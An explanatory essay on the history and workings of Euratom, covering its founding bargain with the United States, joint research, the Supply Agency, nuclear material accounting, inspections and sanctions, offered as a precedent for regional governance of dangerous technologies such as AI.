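# Euratom as a precedent for regional control of dangerous technology, including AI

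## Why Euratom was created and how it is built

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is the body through which European Union member states share nuclear research, manage their supply of nuclear fuel and open their civil nuclear sites to common inspection. Six states founded it by a treaty signed in Rome on 25 March 1957. It is relevant to AI because people who want international rules for AI often cite nuclear history. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. Röhrlich warns against simple analogies, and she writes about the worldwide IAEA rather than Euratom. Euratom is a regional body, and a few neighbouring states gave it powers over their nuclear plants that the IAEA lacks.

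### Reactor fuel, bombs and safeguards

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. A typical power reactor needs a few per cent and a bomb around 90, but much the same equipment can produce both. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms inside a uranium reactor as the fuel burns. Reprocessing, a chemical treatment of the used fuel, separates out the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a weapon. Governments treat enrichment and reprocessing as the sensitive steps because a country that runs reactors but does neither has no easy path from its power stations to a bomb. In the 1950s enrichment was also very expensive. According to Skogmar's *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (1999), American enrichment plants used about 12 per cent of all the electricity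 generated in the United States in 1956.

Banning nuclear material would have ended the civil industry along with the weapons, so governments settled on checking how the material was used. Safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that show whether nuclear material has left its declared use. Under the Euratom Treaty, users may declare any use, and material being processed for a state's defence needs is exempt from safeguards. For this reason Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, argues in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the treaty as such is not a classical non-proliferation instrument. France can build nuclear weapons and belong to Euratom, but a French operator cannot lawfully declare uranium as power-station fuel and then use it for something else.

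The IAEA, based in Vienna, was founded in 1957. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of December 1953, in which the United States offered to share civil nuclear technology. The agency promotes that technology and applies safeguards under agreements with states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other party to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's founders therefore had no worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to rely on, and the IAEA had only just begun operating when their own treaty took effect on 1 January 1958.

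### What the founders wanted

The six were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Energy was the motive they could all state in public. Coal output was falling while demand rose. According to CVCE (1997), a Luxembourg centre for the history of European integration, the Suez crisis of 1956 made dependence on Middle Eastern oil impossible to ignore. CVCE also cites a forecast from the time that Europe's energy imports would double or even triple within a few years. Energy already cost about twice as much in Europe as in America. When the six foreign ministers met at Messina in June 1955, they spoke of a coming "new industrial revolution" driven by atomic energy. A few weeks earlier, however, American officials had told a visiting European official that economic atomic power was a considerable time away and that raising hopes carried some danger.

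Cost was another reason for creating Euratom. The EU's summary of the treaty, *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)*, explains that the states joined forces because none could meet the investment costs alone. France was ahead of its five partners, but its nuclear programme was roughly a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's, by Skogmar's figures. CVCE's *Euratom* (1997) also attributes French enthusiasm to self-interest, because if its partners helped pay for civil research, France could spend its own money on military research.

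France began moving towards a bomb before the negotiations opened. At the end of 1954 the government allowed secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a nuclear submarine, and in May 1955 it set aside secret funds for them. Above all, the French wanted an enrichment plant. They asked Britain for the technology but learned in February 1955 that the Americans had blocked the deal. A jointly financed European plant then seemed the next best option. According to CVCE, the French government would accept Euratom only if France remained free to pursue its own weapons without Euratom's supervision.

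That condition conflicted with the wish to bind West Germany. Allied occupation rules had barred the country from significant nuclear work until 1955, when the agreements that restored its sovereignty lifted the ban. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised not to manufacture atomic weapons on West German territory, but Skogmar points out that the promise was unilateral, came with a legal reservation about changed circumstances, and rested on a treaty valid only until 1998. Franz-Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, opposed Euratom on free-market grounds but admitted in private that he wanted to keep a German weapons option open. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the earlier European Coal and Steel Community, wanted German civil reactors inside a European structure from the start because he opposed national nuclear weapons for any of the six countries, including France. In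 January 1956 his Action Committee called for a Euratom with exclusively peaceful purposes.

Monnet's version failed in Paris. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, proposed a compromise under which no member would test a bomb for five years, and after that the members would vote. The French government could accept this because no French weapon would be ready sooner anyway, and it told parliament so. In July 1956 the deputies backed Euratom by 332 votes to 181.

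The Americans wanted Euratom more than they wanted the Common Market, which they thought a remote prospect. They also held most of what the Europeans needed, namely enriched uranium and the only efficient method of making it. In a message to its embassies in May 1956, the State Department set one firm condition for cooperation. Euratom had to have real common authority over nuclear fuel, as complete as if it owned the fuel, so that it could make the same promises about peaceful use that national governments made in their own agreements with Washington. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, the treaty's safeguards article existed primarily to make imports from America possible, since these had to remain civilian and traceable. The Americans would not share their enrichment technology, but they offered enriched uranium at low prices, which made a European enrichment plant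 look like a waste of money. Only France still wanted a plant, and it started one alone.

Adenauer and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, settled most of the remaining issues in Paris in November 1956, at the height of the Suez crisis. Adenauer accepted that France could continue research leading to a nuclear explosion in four years, and German negotiators dropped their demand for inspection of everything, including military plants. Mollet accepted exceptions to Euratom's planned monopoly on fuel purchases and agreed to finish the Common Market treaty, which mattered more to Germany, at the same time. The result was openly unequal because French officials could see into all of Germany's nuclear sector through Euratom, while German officials could see only the part of the French sector that Paris chose to call civil.

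The relative weight of these motives is debatable. Skogmar concludes that Euratom became, in the long run, mainly an arrangement for keeping West Germany a non-nuclear-weapon state. He works largely from American diplomatic papers, and the German question dominated American thinking. A history based on the files of Europe's energy ministries would probably give more space to coal and oil. But his reading explains why the safeguards survived after cheap oil and plentiful uranium had made the rest of Euratom's work much less urgent, which the energy motive cannot explain.

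### The bargain of 1958

The American condition became a contract on 8 November 1958, in Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (1958). Euratom and the United States planned to have American-type reactors with a total capacity of about one million kilowatts operating in the six countries by the end of 1963, though two reactors could take until 1965. They put the capital cost at no more than 350 million dollars, of which the United States would lend up to 135 million. Each side would also contribute about 50 million dollars to joint research over the first five years. For fuel, the US Atomic Energy Commission would sell up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in enriched uranium.

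The American commission sold the uranium to Euratom itself, which kept legal title and distributed the material to authorised users. Euratom guaranteed that none of it would be used for atomic weapons, weapons research "or any other military purpose". The guarantee also covered whatever came out of the reactors, including plutonium bred from American fuel. To back the guarantee, Euratom had to run its own control system on agreed principles. It had to approve the design of plants that handled the material, require operating records, store surplus plutonium and enriched uranium in its own facilities, and send inspectors with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. The agreement made continued cooperation "contingent" on satisfactory safeguards, so the programme could end if the system fell short.

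These terms were stricter than the treaty, which allowed a member state to put its own uranium to military use. For France, the ban on military use of American uranium came from the supplier's contract, and Euratom's inspectors had to enforce it alongside the treaty's looser rule about declared use. This also explains the demand for traceability, since inspectors couldn't enforce a ban based on origin without knowing where each batch came from.

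Unusually, the deal let the buyers inspect themselves. In its agreements with individual countries, the United States reserved the right to carry out its own inspections. Monnet had urged self-inspection on the Americans in April 1956, and according to Skogmar, this was the only time the United States accepted it for exported nuclear resources. A progress report by the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which the executive secretary of the National Security Council circulated in 1958 (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), records that the IAEA's director general, Sterling Cole, thought his agency should safeguard the material. The State Department and the Commission also expected complaints from countries that had accepted American inspectors. They defended the exception by citing the six countries' ties to the United States through NATO and America's traditional support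 for European unity, and they judged IAEA inspection "politically infeasible at this time".

Two of those reasons are political and have little to do with whether self-inspection works. The terms gave better assurance, because American officials would help set up the system, would consult and exchange visits with the people running it, and could stop the programme. The threat to stop it was credible because Europe could not buy enriched uranium in such quantities anywhere else. Cole won smaller concessions for the IAEA, which got first refusal on plutonium that Euratom did not need and Euratom's agreement to consult it about making the two systems reasonably compatible.

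### Promotion and control under one treaty

Both sides of that bargain appear in the treaty's opening articles. Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Community the task of creating the conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Article 2 lists eight duties, including promoting research, setting health standards and securing a regular and equitable supply of fuel. The fifth, Article 2(e), requires the Community to supervise nuclear materials to ensure that nobody diverts them from their intended use.

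Euratom both promotes the nuclear industry and polices it. A Joint Research Centre and a Supply Agency support the industry's growth, while the Commission's inspectors, who have direct powers inside nuclear plants, do the policing. A modern regulator would usually see a conflict of interest in this arrangement. In 1957 the two aims supported each other, because the United States would not have supplied fuel without credible inspection, and without that fuel there would have been little industry to promote. The two aims may not always be compatible, and the treaty has no mechanism for separating them.

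Euratom is legally separate from the European Union for historical reasons. It began with its own Commission and Council, which a treaty that took effect on 1 July 1967 merged into the institutions of the European Economic Community, later the European Union. The Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002, leaving Euratom as the last of the old Communities. Under Article 184 of its treaty, Euratom is still a legal person that can hold property and sign international agreements in its own name, although it shares the EU's Commission, Council and Court of Justice. EU law applies where the Euratom Treaty has no specific rule, and the Euratom rule prevails where the two conflict.

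One consequence is that the European Parliament has only the right to be consulted on Euratom matters, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, though it has gained lawmaking powers over most of the Union's business over the decades. Governments have been reluctant to reopen the treaty, partly because nuclear power divides their voters, and the text has changed little since 1957.

All 27 EU member states belong to Euratom, including several with no nuclear power stations. Britain left on 31 January 2020, though the rules continued to apply during a transition that ran to the end of that year. Its departure shows what membership had provided. Euratom's inspectors had checked British civil nuclear sites, so Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act in June 2018 to provide for a domestic system. Britain also lost the cover of Euratom's cooperation agreements with suppliers such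 as the United States, Canada and Australia, and needed its own arrangements with them and with the IAEA. It now has a cooperation agreement with Euratom as well.

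## Shared research and common fuel supply

Euratom's founders expected nuclear power to grow quickly. In November 1956 the six foreign ministers asked three experts, the so-called Three Wise Men, how much atomic energy their countries could produce in the near future. *A Target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957) proposed 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967. The six countries' national plans added up to only about 6 million kilowatts. The experts estimated that local coal, gas and water power could meet at most a third of the expected growth in electricity demand, and that imported oil or coal would have to meet the rest unless nuclear stations did. They then checked whether industry could build that much nuclear capacity. Britain expected its firms to be able to build 10 to 12 million kilowatts by 1965, half of it for export, and the six had about 1.6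 times Britain's engineering capacity.

Guzzetti (1995), in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, counts 17 working nuclear power stations in the Community by 1968. Their combined capacity was 2.2 million kilowatts, about 15 per cent of the target and little more than a third of the national plans. Nuclear electricity could not yet compete with the cheap oil of the mid-1960s. Euratom also could not make anyone build a reactor. Under Articles 40 to 43 of the treaty, the Commission publishes "illustrative programmes" with production targets. Companies tell it about large investments three months before they sign the first contracts, and it gives its views, but the companies and governments make the decisions.

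### Research in five-year programmes

The treaty's research powers are also weak. Under Article 5, the Commission may ask governments and companies for their research plans and issue opinions that discourage duplication, but nobody has to follow them. Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the Council to approve the Community's own research programmes unanimously and limits each one to five years. Laboratories with permanent staff and expensive reactors therefore depended on all the governments agreeing again every few years.

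The founders wrote the first research programme, for 1958 to 1962, into the treaty. It provided 215 million units of account, each worth one US dollar, including 66 million for laboratories and 60 million for prototype reactors. This was less than a quarter of what the member states were spending on the same subjects.

The Commission had planned to build a new research centre but decided to take over national ones instead. The Joint Research Centre grew from four sites: Ispra in Italy, Karlsruhe in Germany, Geel in Belgium and Petten in the Netherlands. Ispra, which was nearly complete when Italy agreed to hand it over in 1959, was a general nuclear laboratory and employed more than half of the centre's 1,466 scientific and technical staff in 1961. Karlsruhe came to specialise in plutonium fuel, Geel in precise nuclear measurements and Petten in testing materials. Talks about a French site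 at Grenoble failed. Taking over existing sites saved time and money, but it scattered the centre across four countries. Ispra also had little autonomy, and an account reproduced by CVCE describes its staff as impatient with the system Brussels thought necessary.

More than half of Euratom's research money between 1958 and 1967, about 350 million units, went to outside bodies. Most of that paid for "contracts of association", under which Euratom sent its own scientists and engineers to work on a national project and covered an average of 40 per cent of the cost. The treaty did not explicitly provide for them, but they suited governments that wanted to keep their own projects.

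### The crisis of the 1960s

About half of the research budget in the first two programmes went to reactors, where national interests differed most. American companies sold reactors that used enriched uranium and were cooled by ordinary water. France and Britain had developed gas-cooled, graphite-core reactors that ran on natural uranium. France preferred these largely because they needed no American enrichment. Euratom helped to pay for seven power stations in return for access to what their builders learned, and six of them were of the American type. The French government objected to this help for American designs, while German officials regarded the payments as hidden subsidies.

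Funding caused another dispute. Unlike the Coal and Steel Community, Euratom had no income of its own. France and Germany each paid 30 per cent of the research budget, Italy 23 per cent, Belgium 9.9, the Netherlands 6.9 and Luxembourg 0.2. The smaller contributors had little nuclear industry and feared that joint research would mainly benefit French and German companies. They asked for *juste retour*, a fair return, meaning contracts and laboratories on their own territory in proportion to what they paid. France replied that contracts should go to the most experienced centres, many of which were French.

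Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in France in 1958, made agreement harder still because he opposed giving European bodies authority over states. After a quarrel about inspections, his government did not reappoint the Euratom Commission's president, Étienne Hirsch. Pierre Châtenet, a Gaullist, replaced him in January 1962, and from then on the Council needed unanimity for all important decisions.

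The second programme, for 1963 to 1967, had a budget of 425 million units. In 1964 the Commission asked for another 50 million because prices and wages had risen. When the Council discussed the request in May 1965, governments sent their foreign ministers instead of the usual science ministers, and the meeting turned into an argument about what Euratom was for. France complained that there were too many minor projects and that contracts were awarded by nationality. Germany wanted industry to take the lead, and Italy and the Benelux countries wanted power stations built quickly with American reactors, which were then the cheapest.

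The ministers settled on 430.5 million units, a rise of 5.5 million. They also moved 34.8 million from other projects to Ispra and a few priorities. They made the Commission seek approval for spending month by month, so it could not start anything new. In 1967, when the three Communities merged their executives, the Council extended the old programme for a year instead of agreeing a third. It did not adopt another multi-year programme until February 1973.

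The Orgel reactor, Ispra's main project, shows how this affected the research. The second programme set aside 57 million units for Orgel, which was to use natural uranium with heavy water and an organic liquid as coolant. The Commission chose this type partly because no member state was developing it. This avoided competition with national programmes but meant that no national industry was waiting to buy the reactor. When Euratom presented Orgel to companies in October 1965, most had made their basic investments years before. In 1967, only one consortium, which had already built the project's test reactor, answered the call for a prototype design. The Council abandoned Orgel in June 1969, after the test reactor had passed to Italy.

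An attempt to build a common fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fissile material than it uses, also failed. According to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, the Community then gave up on developing its own commercial reactor. In 1969 France dropped natural-uranium reactors, and its electricity company chose American technology. The countries that had argued over reactor types for most of the decade ended up building much the same type, under American licences and outside Euratom.

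### Fusion and the joint undertaking

Research on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, went much better. From 1959 Euratom signed contracts of association with the main fusion laboratories in France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, and a liaison group kept them informed of each other's work. Guzzetti calls fusion the only field in which Euratom could coordinate all the main research centres from the beginning. Euratom's early annual reports presented fusion as a future generation of power reactors. As that prospect grew more distant, the work became basic physics, and governments had less reason to protect a national industry.

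Euratom built its large fusion experiment, the Joint European Torus (JET), through a joint undertaking, a body the Council can create under Articles 45 to 51 of the treaty for a project of fundamental importance to the nuclear industry. Anyone may propose one, and the Commission investigates and gives its opinion. The Council then decides matters such as the location and statutes by qualified majority, but it must be unanimous if the Community is to contribute money or a non-member state is to take part. A joint undertaking is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in every member state, and the Council may grant it privileges such as tax exemptions.

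In the early years, joint undertakings mostly supported national power stations. A planned Community plant for reprocessing used fuel was never built, and neither was the joint enrichment plant. The Council created the JET undertaking in 1978, and Guzzetti credits it with proving that joint undertakings were valuable for research. Its fusion machine ran at Culham in England from 1983 to 2023. The machine never produced more fusion power than it took to heat the fuel, but it gave European physicists a larger experiment than national laboratories had built on their own. The EU has since used joint undertakings outside nuclear research, including for its supercomputers.

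Fusion now gets most of Euratom's research money. The Commission's work programme for 2026 and 2027 provides 330 million euros, with 222 million for fusion and 108 million for fission (Damiani 2026, *European Union to invest €330 million in Euratom Research and Training Programme*). The fission money goes mainly to waste, radiation protection, materials, and the safety of existing and new reactors. The Joint Research Centre still has a large share of the wider programme, which launched in 2021 with a budget of 1.38 billion euros, 38.5 per cent of it for the centre's own work, according to EU Monitor. Part of the new fusion money will support a partnership with private companies to bring fusion power to the grid. If the partnership succeeds, governments may start to compete over fusion as they once did over reactors.

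### The Supply Agency

The founders expected uranium to be scarce, and they gave Euratom far more power over fuel than over research. Article 52 creates a Supply Agency with a right of option, which means that producers in the Community must offer it their ores and nuclear fuel before they use, transfer or store them. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community.

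Under Article 60, users tell the Agency how much they need, when and at what price, and producers tell it what they can offer. The Agency collects the orders and announces the terms on which it can meet them. If supply falls short, it shares the material out in proportion to the orders, which would prevent large countries and companies from buying up scarce fuel before the others. Article 66 lets users buy directly from abroad if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time or can do so only at excessive prices.

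The expected shortage did not come, and from May 1960 a simplified procedure let users of natural uranium negotiate directly with a supplier of their choice. They had to follow the Agency's general conditions and send it the contract. If the Agency did not object within eight days, it was treated as having concluded the contract itself. For enriched uranium and plutonium, the Agency mainly handled deliveries under the 1958 agreement with the United States.

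France tested whether these powers still had legal force. Under Article 76, the Council could confirm the supply rules after seven years; otherwise, new rules were to replace them. The Commission proposed changes in November 1964, but the Council never decided on them. The French government concluded that the whole chapter had lapsed, and its atomic energy commission began trading without the Agency. It bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from a German centre and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and sold about 2,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to Italy. The European Commission took France to court in March 1971.

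France argued that the Agency's role had been purely formal from the start and that nobody had suffered from its absence. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) went against France on the contracts but dismissed a complaint about missing annual reports. The Court held that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and could not take back the powers they had transferred unless the treaty expressly allowed it. The supply rules remained in force "on a temporary basis" until the Council replaced them, even if easy market conditions made them less necessary.

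In *Permanence of Powers*, the American lawyer Peter Brush explains that the case mattered beyond uranium because the Court treated the Agency's powers as permanent, even though the Agency is a subordinate body controlled by the Commission. After the ruling, a government could no longer argue that a European power had expired because it had been little used. However, the ruling did not make the Agency a central buyer, and the supposedly temporary rules are still in the treaty.

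Today the Agency has 17 staff in Luxembourg. It processed 266 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2025, and since 2008 its statutes have also made it an observatory of the nuclear market. The EU still depends on Russia for part of its nuclear fuel supply. According to the Agency's *Market Observatory*, Russia supplied 15.98 per cent of the natural uranium delivered to EU electricity companies in 2025, 24.40 per cent of conversion, the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment, and 22.55 per cent of enrichment. It delivered more of all three than in 2024, although its share of enrichment fell by a percentage point because European plants expanded faster. None of the natural uranium delivered that year was mined in the EU.

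Finished fuel is harder to replace than ore. Bruegel's *Ending European Union imports of Russian uranium* counts 19 Soviet-designed VVER reactors in the EU, which need fuel designed specifically for them. By the end of 2025 all their operators had contracts with non-Russian suppliers, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026). Those contracts reduce the danger of a sudden cut-off, but new fuel still has to be licensed, made and delivered. Companies have also stockpiled uranium since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On average they own enough for more than three reloads, and every company has enough for at least one.

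In principle the EU can use the Agency's signature to restrict Russian imports. The Commission can issue directives to the Agency and veto its decisions, and it planned to propose limits on new Russian contracts that the Agency co-signs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, postponed the proposal because he wanted to deal with Russian gas first. The legal power has existed since 1958, but using it could raise costs or interrupt supply for the countries that run Russian-designed reactors.

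### What Community ownership means

The treaty goes further with the materials most readily used in a bomb. Under Article 86, the Community owns special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, if they are subject to Euratom safeguards. American law in 1957 also reserved ownership of such material to the government, so the rule was less unusual then than it seems now.

In practice the holder keeps nearly all the usual rights and risks of ownership. Article 87 gives companies and states an unlimited right to use and consume material they have properly acquired, as long as they follow the treaty's rules. Article 89 sets up a special financial account. Suppose a company imports enriched uranium worth 10 million euros. The uranium becomes Community property, so the company receives a credit of 10 million. The Community leaves the uranium with the company, so the company also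 receives an equal debit, which cancels the credit. The company bears the loss if the uranium's value later falls to 8 million, and keeps the gain if the value rises.

Euratom's ownership of fissile material gave it a legal basis for the promises the United States wanted about American fuel, and it fits with the Commission's power to withdraw material as a sanction. During the 1971 case, the Commission described supply, supervision and ownership as connected parts of one system. France replied that the safeguards could work without the supply rules. The treaty's wording suggests that the safeguards could also work without Euratom's ownership, since Article 86 makes ownership depend on safeguards and the inspectors' powers do not depend on ownership.

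### Did pooling fail?

In October 1968 the Commission itself told the Council that Euratom had achieved "very few of its aims". That is hard to dispute if Euratom is judged against the goal of a common nuclear industry. Member states had abolished tariffs on nuclear equipment, but they kept their research money for their own industries, and electricity companies ordered from builders in their own countries.

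Some historians object to calling the whole experience a failure. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a study of French and Italian archives, argues that a common nuclear industry would have needed several other kinds of integration first. This is more an explanation of why the industrial policy failed than evidence that it succeeded. Guzzetti makes a stronger case for the research. He argues that useful work in chemistry and metallurgy got an undeserved bad name because the reactor projects collapsed. He admits that this is an impression, because Euratom did not regularly evaluate its results at the time. He also cites a later study of the Joint Research Centre's work from 1974 to 1985, which found many publications with considerable impact but at great expense.

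The supply system has a better claim to lasting value. Its founders meant it to run the market, which it has never done, but because contracts pass through the Agency, the EU can see how much fuel its companies buy from Russia and how much they hold in reserve. Euratom's crisis also changed how European governments shared research. From 1969 they could choose which "supplementary programmes" to join and pay only for those, which is how the Dutch and German governments kept the Petten reactor running.

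## Inspections, sanctions and the division of work with the IAEA

Euratom has direct and detailed control over nuclear material in civil plants, though it never gained much control over research or the fuel trade. Chapter 7 of the treaty places duties on the companies and laboratories that hold the material, and they answer directly to the Commission, not through their national governments. The Commission formed its corps of inspectors in May 1960.

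### Declaring a plant and keeping its books

A company that wants to build a factory in Germany to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium must declare the factory's basic technical characteristics to the Commission under Article 78 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. These include the layout, the routes the material will take and the points where staff can measure it. A company that reprocesses used fuel also needs the Commission's approval for its chemical methods. The IAEA has no such power over operators, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin.

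The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets the deadlines. The company sends a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. It must send details of the owner, site, purpose and capacity by the time it first applies for a construction licence, and the complete declaration at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. After consulting the company and the German government, the Commission issues a decision addressed to the company. The decision divides the factory into "material balance areas", where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It also covers surveillance, sampling and how often staff must take stock.

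The early declaration is part of what the Commission calls safeguards by design. Planning space for a camera or measuring instrument at the design stage is much cheaper than cutting through finished shielding to fit one later. Newcleo, a France-based company developing a lead-cooled fast reactor, has already started the process, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review* (2025).

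Once the factory holds material, Article 79 requires it to keep operating records that allow the Commission to account for that material. The company reports each month's stock changes within 15 days of the end of the month. Every calendar year it takes a physical inventory of all its material, at most 14 months after the last one, and sends the results within 30 days. It reports quantities in grams. It must report without delay any suspected loss, or any barrier failure that would let someone remove material. Material that came with conditions from a foreign supplier carries a code in the accounts, which is how Euratom now provides the traceability that the United States demanded in the 1950s.

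The regulation sets lighter rules for small holders of nuclear material and measures holdings in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. A hundred kilograms of uranium therefore count as 0.16 effective kilograms if enriched to 4 per cent, and as 81 if enriched to 90 per cent. A university laboratory with less than one effective kilogram has far less to declare than a fuel factory.

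The regulation replaced one from 2005 and took effect on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 evaluation found that the old rules had worked but were gradually becoming less effective as technology changed. Besides safeguards by design, the new rules bring more electronic reporting, lighter duties for small users, and questionnaires for deep waste repositories and new types of reactor. Companies do not have to use the new accounting forms until October 2028.

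Article 79 also requires the Council to approve such a regulation, which gave governments a say. Euronews (2024) quoted one diplomat who found the draft "too cumbersome for operators to implement". Another said no country opposed the measures but several wanted to monitor the Commission's inspection powers. The Council approved the text in February 2025, 14 months after the Commission proposed it.

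### How much plutonium can go missing unnoticed

After each physical inventory, the company works out the following sum for every material balance area:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

In an example with invented figures, the German factory starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 980, so its books show 320 kilograms at the end of the year. Staff measure 315, which leaves 5 kilograms unaccounted for.

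A 5-kilogram shortfall can arise without theft, because powder sticks to pipes and equipment, and every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly wrong. Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 kilograms and follows the usual bell curve. If nothing is missing, the measured shortfall will vary around zero and exceed 6.6 kilograms (1.645 × 4) only 5 per cent of the time. Inspectors who can tolerate one false alarm in twenty would set their alarm at 6.6 kilograms, so a 5-kilogram shortfall would not trigger it.

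If someone does take plutonium, the measured loss varies around the amount taken, so the alarm is 95 per cent likely to go off only if that amount is at least 6.6 kilograms above the alarm level, or about 13 kilograms in all. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount with which it can no longer rule out a bomb, is only 8 kilograms. With these errors, a loss of that size would trigger the alarm about 64 per cent of the time, and a loss of 3 kilograms about 19 per cent. A lower alarm level would catch more losses but also cause more false alarms, each of which can stop production for a recount. Measurement errors also tend to grow with the amount of material a plant handles, so the largest plants are the hardest to check this way.

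For this reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. An intact seal on a container indicates that nobody has opened it since the last measurement, so inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras record what happens between visits. Together they can reveal that someone moved a container even when the amount inside is too small to be noticeable in the yearly sum.

Inspectors review the footage in a video review room in Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes an AI tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. It reduced the events that inspectors had to review by hand from 700 in six months to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, also says that it still spots everything that matters, but the centre gives no figure for missed events, and that figure is more important for a safeguards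 system than the time saved.

### Inspection and sanctions

Euratom inspectors first check the operator's records, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*. The operator's declarations must match its accounting records, and its operating records must support those accounts. The operating records must also fit the measurement points in the declared design. Inspectors then check the material itself, putting in more or less effort depending on its type and quantity.

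Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the material or equipment under safeguards, as far as the safeguards require. The Commission consults a government before an inspector's first assignment in that country, but does not have to consult it again for the same inspector's later visits. The government may send a representative with the inspector, but the representative must not delay the inspector.

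If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. A company with something to hide could therefore delay inspectors by a few days at most, and its refusal would draw attention.

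The treaty does not require advance notice, but Euratom announces most inspections because diverting material from many plants, such as power reactors, is technically difficult. It carried out 82 inspections at 48 hours' notice or less, including unannounced ones, in 2020 and 62 in 2021, according to the newest figures in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. The IAEA requested some of these inspections and took part in them.

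If a company breaks the rules, Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions. In order of severity, they are a warning, the loss of special benefits such as financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material. The Commission and the national government choose the administrator together. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. If a government breaks the rules, the Commission can set a deadline for it to comply and then take the case to the Court without the preliminary procedure that ordinary EU law requires.

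The Commission has rarely gone beyond a warning. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, Mildenstein lists eight sanctions decisions between 1990 and 2006. The most severe was the first, in August 1990, when the Commission placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), a German fuel manufacturer, under administration. ANF challenged the decision, and in January 1993 the Court confirmed that the Commission could act against past infringements as well as continuing ones.

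The other seven decisions were warnings. Four went to British operators: the Atomic Energy Authority's sites at Dounreay (1992) and Harwell (2005), the company Jenson Tungsten (1996), and Sellafield (2006). The other three went to a Spanish technical school (1994), the French site at Cadarache (1994), and the Spanish fuel factory at Juzbado (1997). The Commission never published the decisions on Cadarache and Harwell. It issued another warning in 2021.

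Nine decisions in about three decades could mean that operators mostly obey or that the Commission prefers to settle matters quietly. The available sanctions probably also help explain the small number. The treaty provides for no fines, and losing special benefits means little to a company that receives none. For such a company, the next step after a warning is losing control of its business, which is hard to justify for poor bookkeeping.

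### What Euratom does not check

Article 84 forbids discrimination based on the material's intended use, so civil material in France is subject to the same safeguards as civil material in Germany. The article exempts material while it is being specially processed for military needs and when it is later held in a military establishment. In practice, this exemption applies to France, now the only member with nuclear weapons.

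Some French plants handle both civil and military material, or switch between them. Under the 2025 regulation, the company running such a plant still has to account for the civil material, but France can restrict access to parts of the plant for national security reasons. For material that France may later assign to defence, the Commission and the French government agree on the procedures. Euratom's inspectors therefore cannot work out how much plutonium France has in total.

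The other limit applies in every member state. Euratom's inspectors check what an operator has declared against what is actually there, but they do not routinely take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Mildenstein thinks a good case can be made that the treaty would allow them to look for undeclared material, since Article 2(e) is broad and Article 81 gives inspectors wide access, but she finds the opposite case equally plausible given the treaty's original purpose. For now, the IAEA looks for undeclared material.

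### Two inspectorates in the same plants

Euratom had been inspecting plants for almost a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought the IAEA into them as well. The Community's members had asked for the right to make an agreement with the IAEA as a group so that they could keep their own inspection system. The IAEA published the resulting agreement in 1973 as INFCIRC/193. It was the first agreement of its kind under the treaty to cover several states, and it took effect in February 1977. France's separate, voluntary agreement took effect in 1981.

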